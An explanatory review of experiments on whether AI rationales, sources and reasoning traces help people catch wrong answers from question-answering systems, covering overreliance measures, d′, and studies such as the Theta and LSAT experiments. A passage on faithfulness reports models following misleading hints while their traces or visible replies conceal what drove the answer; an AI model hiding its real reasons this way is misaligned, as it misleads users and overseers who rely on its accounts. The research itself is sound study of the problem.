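# Do written and interactive explanations help people check the answers of question-answering systems?

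## What the studies ask people to do and how they are scored

Question-answering systems are programs that take a question in ordinary language and return an answer. Most now also return reasons, which may be a paragraph of justification, a quotation from a document, or a long record of intermediate steps. These reasons might help a reader notice that an answer is wrong, or they might make the wrong answer more convincing. Since the late 2010s, researchers have run experiments to find out which happens and under what conditions.

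In one trial from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), participants see a question asking whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, along with a reply from a system called Theta. Theta answers yes and explains in a short paragraph that Brazil is the largest and most populous country on the continent, and that its population of over 213 million is "a significant majority" of a continental total of around 430 million. Participants must then submit their own answer, which can agree or disagree with Theta's. They can find the mistake using only the figures in the paragraph, since 213 million is just under half of 430 million. Three of the twelve wrong replies in the experiment contradicted themselves in this way, and participants who saw one of the three still agreed with it about 70% of the time.

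The experiment had 308 participants, all adults in the United States, who each answered eight such questions. For the Brazil question, some saw a different reply, which said no and put Brazil at 48% of the continent. Participants could not search the web, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. Along with each answer, they rated their own confidence and how well Theta had justified its reply. Theta was not a real system. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o write the replies in the summer of 2024 by asking it why a given answer, right or wrong, was correct.

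### The questions

The Brazil question allows only two answers, so a person who rejects Theta's yes has answered no. Multiple-choice questions usually offer three to five options, so a reader can rightly reject option B and still choose a wrong answer, such as C when the answer was D. Some researchers score the decision to accept or reject and others score the final answer, so their figures can't be compared directly. The questions range from everyday common sense (what are people trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends?) to the logic puzzles of the American law school admission test and graduate-level science.

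Reading-comprehension questions come with a passage that contains the answer or the facts from which it follows. A reader who has the passage can in principle check any answer against it, but this takes time. Experimenters can make checking harder by using a long passage or by withholding the passage.

Open-domain questions come with no passage, so the system has to find the answer in a large collection such as Wikipedia or produce it from what it learned in training. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) used questions that people had typed into Google, such as "Who is the patron saint of adoptive parents?" Most readers do not know the answer, so an explanation can give them new facts, whereas an explanation of a film review's tone only points to words they can already see. González and colleagues suspect that this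 is why explanations helped in their experiment after failing to help in several others.

### The explanations

The word "explanation" covers things that share little beyond their purpose. Highlights mark the words in the question or passage that supposedly mattered most. They are quick to read but cannot express an inference. For example, highlights can mark two numbers but cannot show that one is less than two thirds of the other.

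Quoted evidence is text that the system copies from a document. González and colleagues' system answered the question about adoptive parents with Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a Wikipedia sentence about his birth name and religious order. The sentence is accurate and describes the man named in the answer, but it has no bearing on adoption. Readers accepted the wrong answer anyway. González and colleagues traced 60 to 65% of readers' errors to plausible but irrelevant explanations like this one. A link to a source provides less evidence than a quotation, since the reader has to open it to learn anything.

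A rationale, such as Theta's paragraph, is new text, written by a model or a person, that gives reasons for an answer. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer, and it can run to thousands of words. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) distinguish the trace from its representation, the form in which readers see it. A program can display reasoning as a plain chain of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a list of smaller problems, and the choice affects how well people find mistakes.

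All of these explanations are static, meaning they don't change once they are on the screen. Readers can question, step through or rearrange an interactive explanation. Kim and colleagues invited participants to write a follow-up question to Theta but never showed a reply, so their experiment counts as a study of static explanations.

### Where model-written rationales came from

Models first learned to write rationales by imitating people. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) started from an existing collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. 6,325 online workers saw the pairs with their correct labels, highlighted the decisive words and explained why each label was right. In one pair, an adult is holding a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The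 worker explained that holding a stick takes hands, so the hands are not empty.

Camburu and colleagues then trained neural networks on these texts and checked 100 test items by hand. A network that chose its label first and then justified it wrote a correct rationale for only 35% of the labels it got right. Networks that wrote the rationale first and based the label on it reached 50%, or 64% with a better architecture, but their labels were about two percentage points less accurate. These models were small by later standards. The order still matters because a rationale written after the answer (a post-hoc explanation) cannot have contributed to it.

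A year later, in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected written rationales for multiple-choice questions in the CoS-E dataset. For the hamburger question, where the right option is "have fun", the worker wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The team trained GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, to write similar sentences from the question and the options alone. A second model that read these sentences before choosing an option answered 72.6% of a development set correctly, compared with 63.8% without them.

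The rationales helped a machine, but it is less clear whether they would help a person. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, later sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by hand and found that 88% added no background knowledge and about 45% only gave away the answer. One worker, asked why a person would like a large house, wrote "This word is most relevant". *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) describes the e-SNLI texts as the first significant step towards explainable inference but an unreliable benchmark, because people word the same reason in so many ways that researchers end up comparing 50 or 100 examples by eye.

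Current language models give explanations without being asked, and they don't need a special dataset of this kind to do so. But this behavior probably has a similar origin. Kim and colleagues attribute it to people's preference for longer, more detailed answers, which developers use as a training signal.

### Plausible and faithful

A model that learns from such material learns what people find a good reason for an answer, which is different from its own reason. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its output. They observe that when a text generator has trained on human explanations, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Theta's paragraph about Brazil is an extreme case. The experimenters chose the answer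 "yes" and then had a model argue for it, so the paragraph could not reflect how a model reached that answer.

Readers tend to take a system's replies as an account of how it reached its answers. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people who worked with ChatGPT considered its replies a more or less faithful account. Three, all of whom knew the technology well, rejected the idea outright.

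Reasoning traces seem more promising, since the model writes them before it answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice exam questions. Each question came with a misleading hint, such as a supposedly leaked answer or a claim that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. Depending on the model, between 39.7% and 89.9% of these traces did. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

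It also matters which text the reader sees. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed the hint to a wrong answer, and searched the trace and the visible reply separately for words that reveal the hint. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared in the trace but not in the reply. The reverse happened in 0.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, whose traces had acknowledged hints most often, left the hint out of its visible reply in 92.5% of its cases. The word search misses paraphrases and counts any use of a word like "pattern" or "source" as an admission. The gap between the two texts is too wide for these errors to explain all of it, but the exact percentages deserve some caution, especially because Young reports that changing the classification method alone can move a measured rate of faithfulness by as much as 30 percentage points.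 A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

Whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning matters less than one might think to somebody who only wants to know whether an answer is right. The Brazil paragraph contains true figures that refute its own conclusion, whatever went on inside the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make very good decisions with it, but they would learn nothing true about the model from the highlights. Better decisions are therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Unfaithfulness does harm in cases like the professor's hint, where a reader works through a respectable argument about chemistry and never learns what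 determined the answer.

### The measures

Every trial ends in one of four ways, because the system is right or wrong and the reader accepts or rejects. Two rates summarise them:

- acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers shown
- acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers shown

Overreliance is accepting the system's answer when it is wrong, so its rate is simply the second figure. Underreliance is rejecting the answer when it is right, and its rate is one minus the first figure. Accuracy, the share of correct judgements, combines the two rates in proportion to how often the system is right. If the system is right with frequency p,

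accuracy = p × (acceptance of right answers) + (1 − p) × (1 − acceptance of wrong answers).

A person's accuracy in judging a system's answers can mislead when reported alone. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Without rationales, a person accepts 60 of the 70 right answers and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. With rationales, the person accepts 65 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The person's accuracy rises from 70% to 71%, even though they accept four more wrong answers.

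| Invented example | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 20 | 24 |
| Underreliance | 14% | 7% |
| Overreliance | 67% | 80% |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 70 | 71 |
| d′ | 0.64 | 0.62 |

With rationales, the person makes one more correct judgement but catches only six of the system's errors, down from ten. A report of this experiment could truthfully say that rationales improved decisions, but they mainly made the person more willing to accept the system's answers.

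The last row of the table separates that willingness from discrimination, which is how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones. The measure comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew up around tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen:

d′ = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% about 2. Without rationales the example gives z(60/70) − z(20/30) = 1.07 − 0.43, or 0.64. With them it gives z(65/70) − z(24/30) = 1.47 − 0.84, which rounds to 0.62. A person who accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 0, however trusting or suspicious that person may be. The average of the two z values captures the general tendency to accept, and in the example it rises from 0.75 to 1.15. (The formula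 breaks down when somebody accepts all or none of the answers in a category, because z is then infinite. With only a few trials per person, researchers have to pool people or apply a correction.)

Unlike d′, accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. If the system is right on only 50 of 100 questions, the same person, with the same two pairs of rates, makes about 60 correct judgements without rationales and about 56 with them. If the system is right on 90, the person makes about 80 without rationales and about 86 with them. Rationales start to improve accuracy when the system is right on about 65. The same behaviour can therefore count as harm in one experiment and as help in another. When the system is right on 90, the person would do better by accepting every answer, which gives 90 correct judgements.

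That last comparison is the idea behind complementary performance, which *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines as a team being more accurate than either the person or the system alone. The standard is demanding, but it doesn't measure how the team reached its accuracy. In the invented example, the person with rationales makes 71 correct judgements, one more than the system's 70. If that person would make fewer than 71 when working alone, the team has achieved complementary performance despite missing 24 of the 30 errors.

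### Compared with what?

Whether an explanation appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. Comparing people who see the system's answer and explanation with people who work without any AI measures the benefit of the whole system, but all of that benefit may come from the answer. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a study needs a group that sees only the answer. A stricter comparison also shows that group the system's confidence, a percentage that takes a second to read and often tracks how likely the system is to be wrong.

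González and colleagues tested several of these side by side, with 75 people in each condition and a system that answered aloud. People who heard only the answer judged it correctly 57.2% of the time. Those who also heard a confidence figure reached 68.1%, and adding one sentence of quoted evidence brought this to 75.6%. The group given evidence therefore did about 18 points better than the group given only the answer (the lenient comparison) and 7.5 points better than the group given the answer and confidence figure (the strict one). Two further groups read the evidence on a screen, and the better of them reached 77.6%. No group read the bare answer or the confidence figure on a screen, so part of that group's lead over the spoken baselines may come from reading rather than listening.

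Links to sources are another useful comparison because they let people check an answer without giving an argument for it. Kim and colleagues tested replies with a rationale, three links, both or neither. The last column below shows d′, calculated from their percentages.

| What Theta showed with its answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
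| Rationale | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Rationale and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values are correct. Kim and colleagues deliberately kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually sounded more likely than the right one. Compared with showing the answer alone, adding a rationale made people accept both right and wrong answers more often. Adding sources made them accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often, and Kim and colleagues report a significant difference between the two effects only for sources. Without the sources condition, the paper could not have shown that three source links helped people spot errors better than a rationale did.

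### Why the system is so often wrong

Theta and the system used by González and colleagues were each right exactly half of the time. Real systems do far better on questions like these. The experimenters lower the accuracy on purpose, usually by choosing which questions to include and sometimes by writing wrong answers.

One reason to use questions that the system gets right only about half the time is that researchers need enough mistakes to estimate a person's overreliance. A system that is right 95% of the time makes only one mistake in 20 questions, which is too few. Another reason is that at 50% accuracy, accepting every answer and rejecting every answer both give a score of 50, so any score clearly above that must come from telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers who are after complementary performance tend to choose a somewhat higher accuracy, about that of an unaided person,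 because people could hardly add anything to a system far better than they are. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, picked law school questions on which their system scored 65% and people 67%.

Making half the answers wrong makes an experiment less realistic. People may grow suspicious if they know that every second answer is wrong, although Kim and colleagues gave no feedback and did not disclose Theta's accuracy, so their participants had little chance to adjust. People who meet an error only once a week may stop checking. An experiment at 50% accuracy measures how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones when both are common, but it gives less evidence about whether they would still be checking after a hundred good answers in a row.

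Incentives also affect how often people accept answers. González and colleagues paid 15 cents for accepting a right answer, deducted 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and paid nothing for a rejection, so accepting was worthwhile whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong. With a heavier penalty, a sensible reader would accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, even if their ability to tell them apart stayed the same.

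### Ratings of trust and helpfulness

Many studies also ask people how much they trusted the system or how helpful they found the explanation. These ratings are easy to collect but are a poor guide to whether people checked the answers. When Theta gave a rationale but no sources, Kim and colleagues' participants rated its justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Without a rationale, the ratings were 2.58 and 2.81. Participants gave higher ratings because reasons were present, whether or not the answer was right. Links had a similar effect on confidence. Adding three sources below right answers raised confidence from 4.55 to 5.50, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

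In González and colleagues' survey, at least 80% of people said the reply was helpful in every condition that included a confidence figure or an explanation. That share hardly differed between these conditions, although accuracy ranged from 68% to almost 78%. Half of the people who heard only the answer also found it helpful.

Lim and colleagues asked 50 people, recruited in university classes, to find errors planted in reasoning traces by GPT-5, and then to name the display they preferred. A plan followed by its execution got the most votes, 13. Its readers located the planted error 57% of the time and reported errors in 19% of the traces that had none. A plain chain of steps got 11 votes, and its readers did better, at 95% and 8%. The two-vote gap is small, as are the numbers per display, but people's stated preferences hardly reflected the large difference in performance.

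Behaviour gives better evidence: whether readers opened a source, how long they took, and whether they can point to the faulty step. These measures still need careful interpretation. Participants were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked on Theta's links and 49.2% when they did not, but people who click may be more careful to begin with.

### Six views

Researchers have drawn different lessons from such experiments. The most sceptical is that rationales persuade more than they inform, so that readers accept more right and wrong answers alike, as Bansal and colleagues found. Others reply that many of the rationales tested were poor, and that better ones do help people catch errors. A third group holds that an explanation helps only if it makes checking the answer less work. Advocates of contrastive explanations want people to see arguments for and against an answer, or for two rival answers,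 before they decide. Proponents of debate would have two models argue before a human judge, in the hope that each exposes the other's mistakes. Those who favour interactive explanations think people should be able to question and explore the reasoning, so that they can follow up their own doubts.

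## The view that rationales persuade more than they inform

The content of a rationale may show readers whether an answer is right, and its mere presence may make the answer seem well founded. Sceptics think the presence has more effect. In their view, fluent reasons add about as much credibility to a wrong answer as to a right one.

There are good psychological reasons to expect rationales to persuade more than they inform. Judging an argument takes effort and knowledge that people asking a question often lack. Kim and colleagues argue that readers without effort or expertise fall back on surface cues such as fluency, and language models write fluently whether or not their answers are right. They cite experiments in which people found explanations compelling even when the explanations had little content, or content that experts considered irrelevant. Bansal and colleagues cite truth-default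 theory, which holds that people assume a speaker is truthful until something makes them suspicious. They also mention anchoring, in which someone who sees an answer and its justification first may never work on the question independently.

The view is still current. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a November paper on clarifying questions, repeats the finding that explanations can lead people to accept more recommendations, both correct and incorrect, without improving the human-AI team's performance. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) raises the same concern about reasoning traces. But most of the argument goes back to a 2021 experiment.

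### The law school experiment

Several earlier papers had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone did better than the person and AI together. In one study, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people accept more of its answers raises their score, so even an explanation that only persuades will look helpful.

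So they chose questions on which the AI was about as good as people. For the law school admission test (LSAT), they took 20 four-option questions from a preparation book. The AI, which participants knew as Marvin, was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the team had trained further on similar exam questions. It got 13 of the 20 right, about the same share as people in a pilot.

RoBERTa could pick an option but could not explain its choice, and the team found no automatic method that wrote reasonable explanations, so they supplied the rationales themselves. One of them shortened the book's explanation of each right answer to at most two sentences. They wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong options in the same tone, so participants who got a wrong recommendation read a competent argument for it.

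About 100 people worked in each of five conditions:

- **No AI:** the question alone.
- **Confidence only:** Marvin's answer, with a percentage for how confident it was.
- **Top answer explained:** the same, plus an argument for Marvin's answer.
- **Top two explained:** the same, plus an argument for Marvin's second choice.
- **Adaptive:** one argument when Marvin's confidence was high, two when it was low.

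The team invented the adaptive condition so that a rival argument would make people think again where the model is most likely to be wrong, without distracting them where it is probably right.

All four groups with AI were more accurate than either people or RoBERTa alone (complementary performance). Those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence scored about a fifth higher than people without AI. None of the groups shown explanations did significantly better.

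People who read an argument for RoBERTa's answer did better than people who saw only the confidence figure when RoBERTa was right, and worse when it was wrong. RoBERTa made 13 right recommendations and seven wrong ones, so in the overall score a gain of five percentage points on the right ones would cancel out a loss of about nine on the wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues show this split in a graph, but the significance tests they report for the LSAT task concern overall accuracy, so it is better to treat the split as a pattern than as a firmly established effect.

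They saw the same pattern when people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, with highlighted words as explanations. On book reviews, however, explaining the top answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. People easily caught most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews by themselves, and the researchers suspect that participants became wary after seeing a few of them.

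When Marvin's confidence was low, people who saw adaptive explanations agreed with it less often than people who always saw a single argument. This didn't make them more accurate overall, and Bansal and colleagues give two likely reasons. When Marvin was confidently wrong, the display showed one argument and no warning. And when people did become suspicious, they still had to solve the problem. On an LSAT question, rejecting Marvin's option leaves three others, and the second argument may not support the right one.

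Few participants said they had used the explanations to check the AI's decisions. In the written comments analysed, 17% did in the review tasks and only 2% in the LSAT task, where arguments are harder to check. Participants still liked having the explanations. In the adaptive group, 63% called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of the group that saw only the AI's confidence.

### Theta with and without reasons

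People wrote RoBERTa's two-sentence rationales. Kim and colleagues asked the same question about text written by a modern chatbot, in the experiment with the invented system Theta. They preregistered the experiment, fixing its design and analysis before collecting data. Every participant saw all eight kinds of reply, and each question was randomly paired with a kind of reply, so differences between the questions should not explain the results.

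Without sources, adding a rationale raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. People also became more confident in both cases. On a seven-point scale, their confidence rose from 4.55 to 5.26 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. (Si and colleagues had already found more acceptance of both in a smaller fact-checking study.)

People don't seem to have studied the rationales closely. On average, they spent about two seconds longer on a right answer when it came with a rationale, and about ten seconds longer on a wrong one. The paragraph about Brazil is about 80 words long, which most adults need about 20 seconds to read with care. Either people skimmed the rationales, or they read them and spent less time thinking than they otherwise would have.

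The effect is harder to interpret because every participant saw replies both with and without reasons, so the bare answers may have looked defective by contrast. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one said that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". Part of the effect may therefore come from distrust of bare answers, and an experiment that showed each person only one kind of reply might find a smaller effect.

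The follow-up questions that participants wrote for Theta give a rough measure of whether they wanted to look further.

| Share who wrote a follow-up question | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Rationale | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Rationale and sources | 12.7% | 25.6% |

The rationale alone reduced questions about as much after wrong answers as after right ones. A fall in questions can be harmless, since a good rationale answers some of them, but ideally people would have more questions after a wrong answer, as they did when sources were present. The percentages probably understate how many people would ask questions in a real conversation, because writing a question took effort and nobody got a reply.

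Sources also had a better effect on acceptance, lowering it for wrong answers and raising it for right ones. People opened a link only about a quarter of the time when they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, though this was higher than the 24.2% for those who didn't and the 19.5% when there were no links. Careful people may be more likely to open links, which could explain some of the difference.

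Kim and colleagues took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found them to be real, relevant and mostly accurate. They warn that broken or irrelevant links might only make a reply look more trustworthy.

Adding a rationale to the links undid most of the benefit. Acceptance of wrong answers rose back to 76.9%, almost the level for an answer with nothing attached. When Theta was wrong, people also opened links a little less often, 22.1% of the time instead of 27.9%, although the overall effect of rationales on clicking fell just short of significance. This is some of the best evidence for the sceptical view, because the same readers could still check the answer but caught fewer mistakes when a rationale appeared above the links.

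The contradictory rationales are evidence against this view. Besides the Brazil reply, one ranked skin above lungs for water content but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Another described the platypus as the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs. People accepted wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the rationale was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. So at least some of them read and used the rationales' content, and 19 participants said so in their comments.

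The gain is smaller than it looks, because people accepted wrong answers about 73% of the time when they saw no rationale. A contradiction mostly cancelled the persuasive effect of giving reasons. The comparison also rests on three questions that happened to produce contradictions, and those questions may have been easier in other ways. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) concludes that people are largely sensitive to the consistency of a reply but less so to its correctness. That seems right and unsurprising, since readers can spot a contradiction within a paragraph but need outside knowledge to notice a consistent falsehood.

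### Does accepting more mean learning nothing?

Rationales can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones even when they lead readers to accept more of both. Sceptics often overlook this and infer from the rise in both acceptance rates that rationales are uninformative. Suppose rationales raise acceptance of right answers from 50% to 80%, and of wrong ones from 40% to 50%. Readers are now more willing to accept answers in general, including wrong ones, but they are also much better at telling right from wrong, with d′ rising from 0.25 to 0.84. Both rates can rise whether discrimination improves, stays the same or gets worse, so which of these has happened depends on the size of the two increases.

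In the Theta experiment, the rationale seems to have consistently made people more likely to accept answers, with no consistent change in how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Without sources, it raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones (11.0 points against 4.6), and d′ rose by 0.17. With sources, it raised acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones (8.7 points against 6.5), and d′ fell by 0.05. The general tendency to accept, measured as the average of the two z values, rose by nearly the same amount without sources (0.25) as with them (0.24).

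These results don't rule out a modest improvement. Each participant saw each type of reply only once, so every percentage has a margin of error of about five points either way. Participants may also have learned something even though they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Somebody who accepted the wrong answer about mammals, for example, may have learned that echidnas lay eggs but not used that fact to judge the answer.

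Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, examined the same issue in the LSAT data. They consider the cases where the person's own answer and the AI's differ, and ask how much accuracy people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it on the wrong questions:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

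R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who always picks the better of the two answers. Rᵐ is the best score someone could get by following the AI exactly as often as the real person did, and B is the real person's score. Δ is R minus the score from always following whichever partner is better overall.

For example, a person and an AI might disagree on ten questions, with the AI right on six and the person right on four. Always following the AI scores 6 and the ideal is 10, so Δ is 4. A person who follows the AI seven times can score at most 9, because at least one of those seven answers must be wrong. If two of the seven are wrong, the person has also rejected one correct AI answer and scores 7. The reliance loss is then (10 − 9) ÷ 4, or 0.25, and the discrimination loss is (9 − 7) ÷ 4, or 0.5.

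Guo and colleagues found that people in the LSAT experiment followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but lost very little by doing so. Nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. The main analysis uses a very demanding ideal that in effect knows which answer is right on each question, which makes the loss from following the AI on the wrong questions look especially large. But they reached the same conclusions with a less demanding ideal.

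This supports the sceptics' main point, since the rationales did not help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. But it also counts against the usual explanation, that people trust the AI too much. If people's overall level of trust was about right, a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped them very little.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) partly supports this view. It found that people had some ability to tell when an AI's predictions were right, and that explanations did not significantly change this ability. However, the study's tasks were not question answering.

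Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed 27 students picture puzzles in three stages. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a written rationale or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. The explanations made them more confident, which the AI's answer alone had not done, but no more accurate. The explanations did not make them accept more wrong answers, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer twice.

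Some evidence goes against the strong form of the view. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who questioned a language model about its answer moved towards that answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. In the preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people talked to the real ChatGPT, which got 34 of 48 questions right in its first reply and 13 wrong. They ended up agreeing with 33 of the 34 right answers and nine of the 13 wrong ones. They overrelied on ChatGPT a lot, but they accepted wrong answers much less often than right ones. Neither study isolates the effect of the rationale, because people could also ask questions, and the ChatGPT users could check sources.

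Accepting more answers doesn't always make people less accurate. If the rates from the Theta experiment held for a system that was right 90% of the time, a rationale without sources would raise people's accuracy from about 63% to 72%.

### How defenders of rationales reply

Defenders of rationales object first that the evidence comes from weak models. The LSAT experiment is an unusual case because people, not the model, wrote the rationales, and they deliberately matched the arguments for wrong options to the others in tone and length. A model that has made a mistake may skip a step or invent a fact, and a reader might notice. The matching removed many such clues, and the rationales were only two sentences long, which left little room for a flaw to show. Cohen and colleagues have since found that rationales from ChatGPT-5 helped students considerably more than the human-written ones, whether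 the AI was right or wrong. This is strong evidence against the claim that rationales can only persuade.

Using a newer model doesn't by itself solve the problem, though. ChatGPT-4o wrote Theta's rationales, and they still made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Defenders can object that the model was told what to argue. Kim and colleagues reply that its rationales were similar to what ChatGPT wrote when they simply asked it the question.

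Another objection is that the participants were online workers with no stake in the answers, and people who cared might read more carefully. This is a fair criticism of the Theta experiment, which paid everyone $3.75 regardless of how well they did. It applies less to the LSAT experiment, where workers had to answer two screening questions correctly, and only 35% passed and finished the task. They earned 30 cents for each right answer plus a bonus of up to three dollars, which came to about $23 an hour on average. They had good reason to try, but hardly any of them reported using the arguments to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues accept that experts might behave differently. But many people who ask a chatbot a question are neither experts nor paid for being right, so online workers may be a reasonable stand-in for them.

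The last reply is that the LSAT experiment doesn't show that the rationales were uninformative, because people without a rationale still saw how confident the model was. If a rationale and a confidence figure help people spot the same errors, adding the rationale to the figure won't help, even if the rationale would have helped on its own. This comparison is right for a designer deciding what to put on the screen, but too strict for deciding whether readers learn anything from a rationale. The Theta experiment used the more lenient comparison, with no confidence figure in any condition, and there too the rationales increased acceptance far more than they improved discrimination.

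## The view that better rationales do help people catch errors

Defenders of rationales think a good one sets out the facts and steps behind an answer, so that a reader can find the step that fails and often work out the right answer from there. They are encouraged by the people who used Theta's figures for Brazil to see that its answer was wrong. In their view, the disappointing experiments mostly used rationales that gave readers little to follow, because some were too vague and others were written by people trying to make a wrong option sound right.

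Sceptics think rationales mainly persuade, so they expect a better-written rationale to make people accept more wrong answers. Defenders, who think rationales inform, expect it to make people accept fewer wrong answers while still accepting the right ones.

### Rationales that give the answer away

A rationale leaks the answer when readers can tell from it which option is meant without following any reasoning. In the CoS-E dataset, one worker had to explain where to find a cheap book and wrote "discount shop retail shop", which points to the option "discount store" but gives no reason for it. For a question about what would stop being true of a basketball with a hole in it, a worker wrote that air can't stay in an object with a hole. This gives the fact needed to answer the question without mentioning the right option, "full of air". Sun and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the CoS-E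 rationales were like this, with useful knowledge and no leak.

Leaks make poor rationales look good in automatic tests. Sun and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model from 2019, with a small share of the CoS-E texts and then gave it rationales. It chose the right option 89% of the time when the rationale leaked the answer and contained no knowledge, but 60% when it contained knowledge and didn't leak. A version of T5 trained without rationales scored 47% and 41% on the same two groups of questions.

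Good rationales also reveal the answer, as arguments that establish an answer usually do. ECQA, a later dataset for the same questions as CoS-E, has longer rationales that explain why the right option is right and the others are wrong. Raters compared the two datasets on 120 questions and found background knowledge in 86% of the ECQA rationales and 30% of the CoS-E ones. But when people saw the options and a rationale without the question, they guessed the right answer for 78% of ECQA rationales and 43% of CoS-E ones.

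Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, likewise say that a leak doesn't make an explanation bad, and they correct for it instead. They measure how much an explanation helps a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer. They calculate the gain separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't, and then give the two groups equal weight:

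adjusted score = ½ × (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy by 30 percentage points, while the other 20 raise it by 5. The plain average gain is 25 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is 17.5. Four years later, *RORA* (2024) found that existing measures still gave higher scores to rationales that restated the answer, and proposed a measure designed to avoid this.

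For somebody checking a system, a rationale that leaks the answer is mostly harmless but useless, because the answer is already on the screen. If the answer is wrong, a rationale that leaks it without adding any knowledge only repeats the wrong answer. Background knowledge at least gives the reader something to check. The models of the time supplied less of it than people did. In a separate comparison, raters found background knowledge in 63% of the human-written ECQA rationales and 42% of those that T5 wrote after training on them. But all these raters were judging rationales for correct answers, so the study doesn't show whether more knowledge would have helped them catch a wrong one.

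### How often early rationales helped

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer a question, read a model's rationale and answer again, to test whether the rationale changed their answers. Some were yes-or-no questions that required several facts, such as whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. Others were multiple-choice science questions. Five people answered each question, and the researchers counted the majority's answer. The rationales came from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and two sizes of T5.

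Joshi and colleagues called a rationale useful if people answered wrongly before reading it and correctly after, and not useful if they were wrong after reading it. If people were right both times, the researchers called its effect unclear. On the yes-or-no questions, 18% of rationales were useful, 35% were not, and 47% were unclear. On the science questions, 15% were useful and 55% were not.

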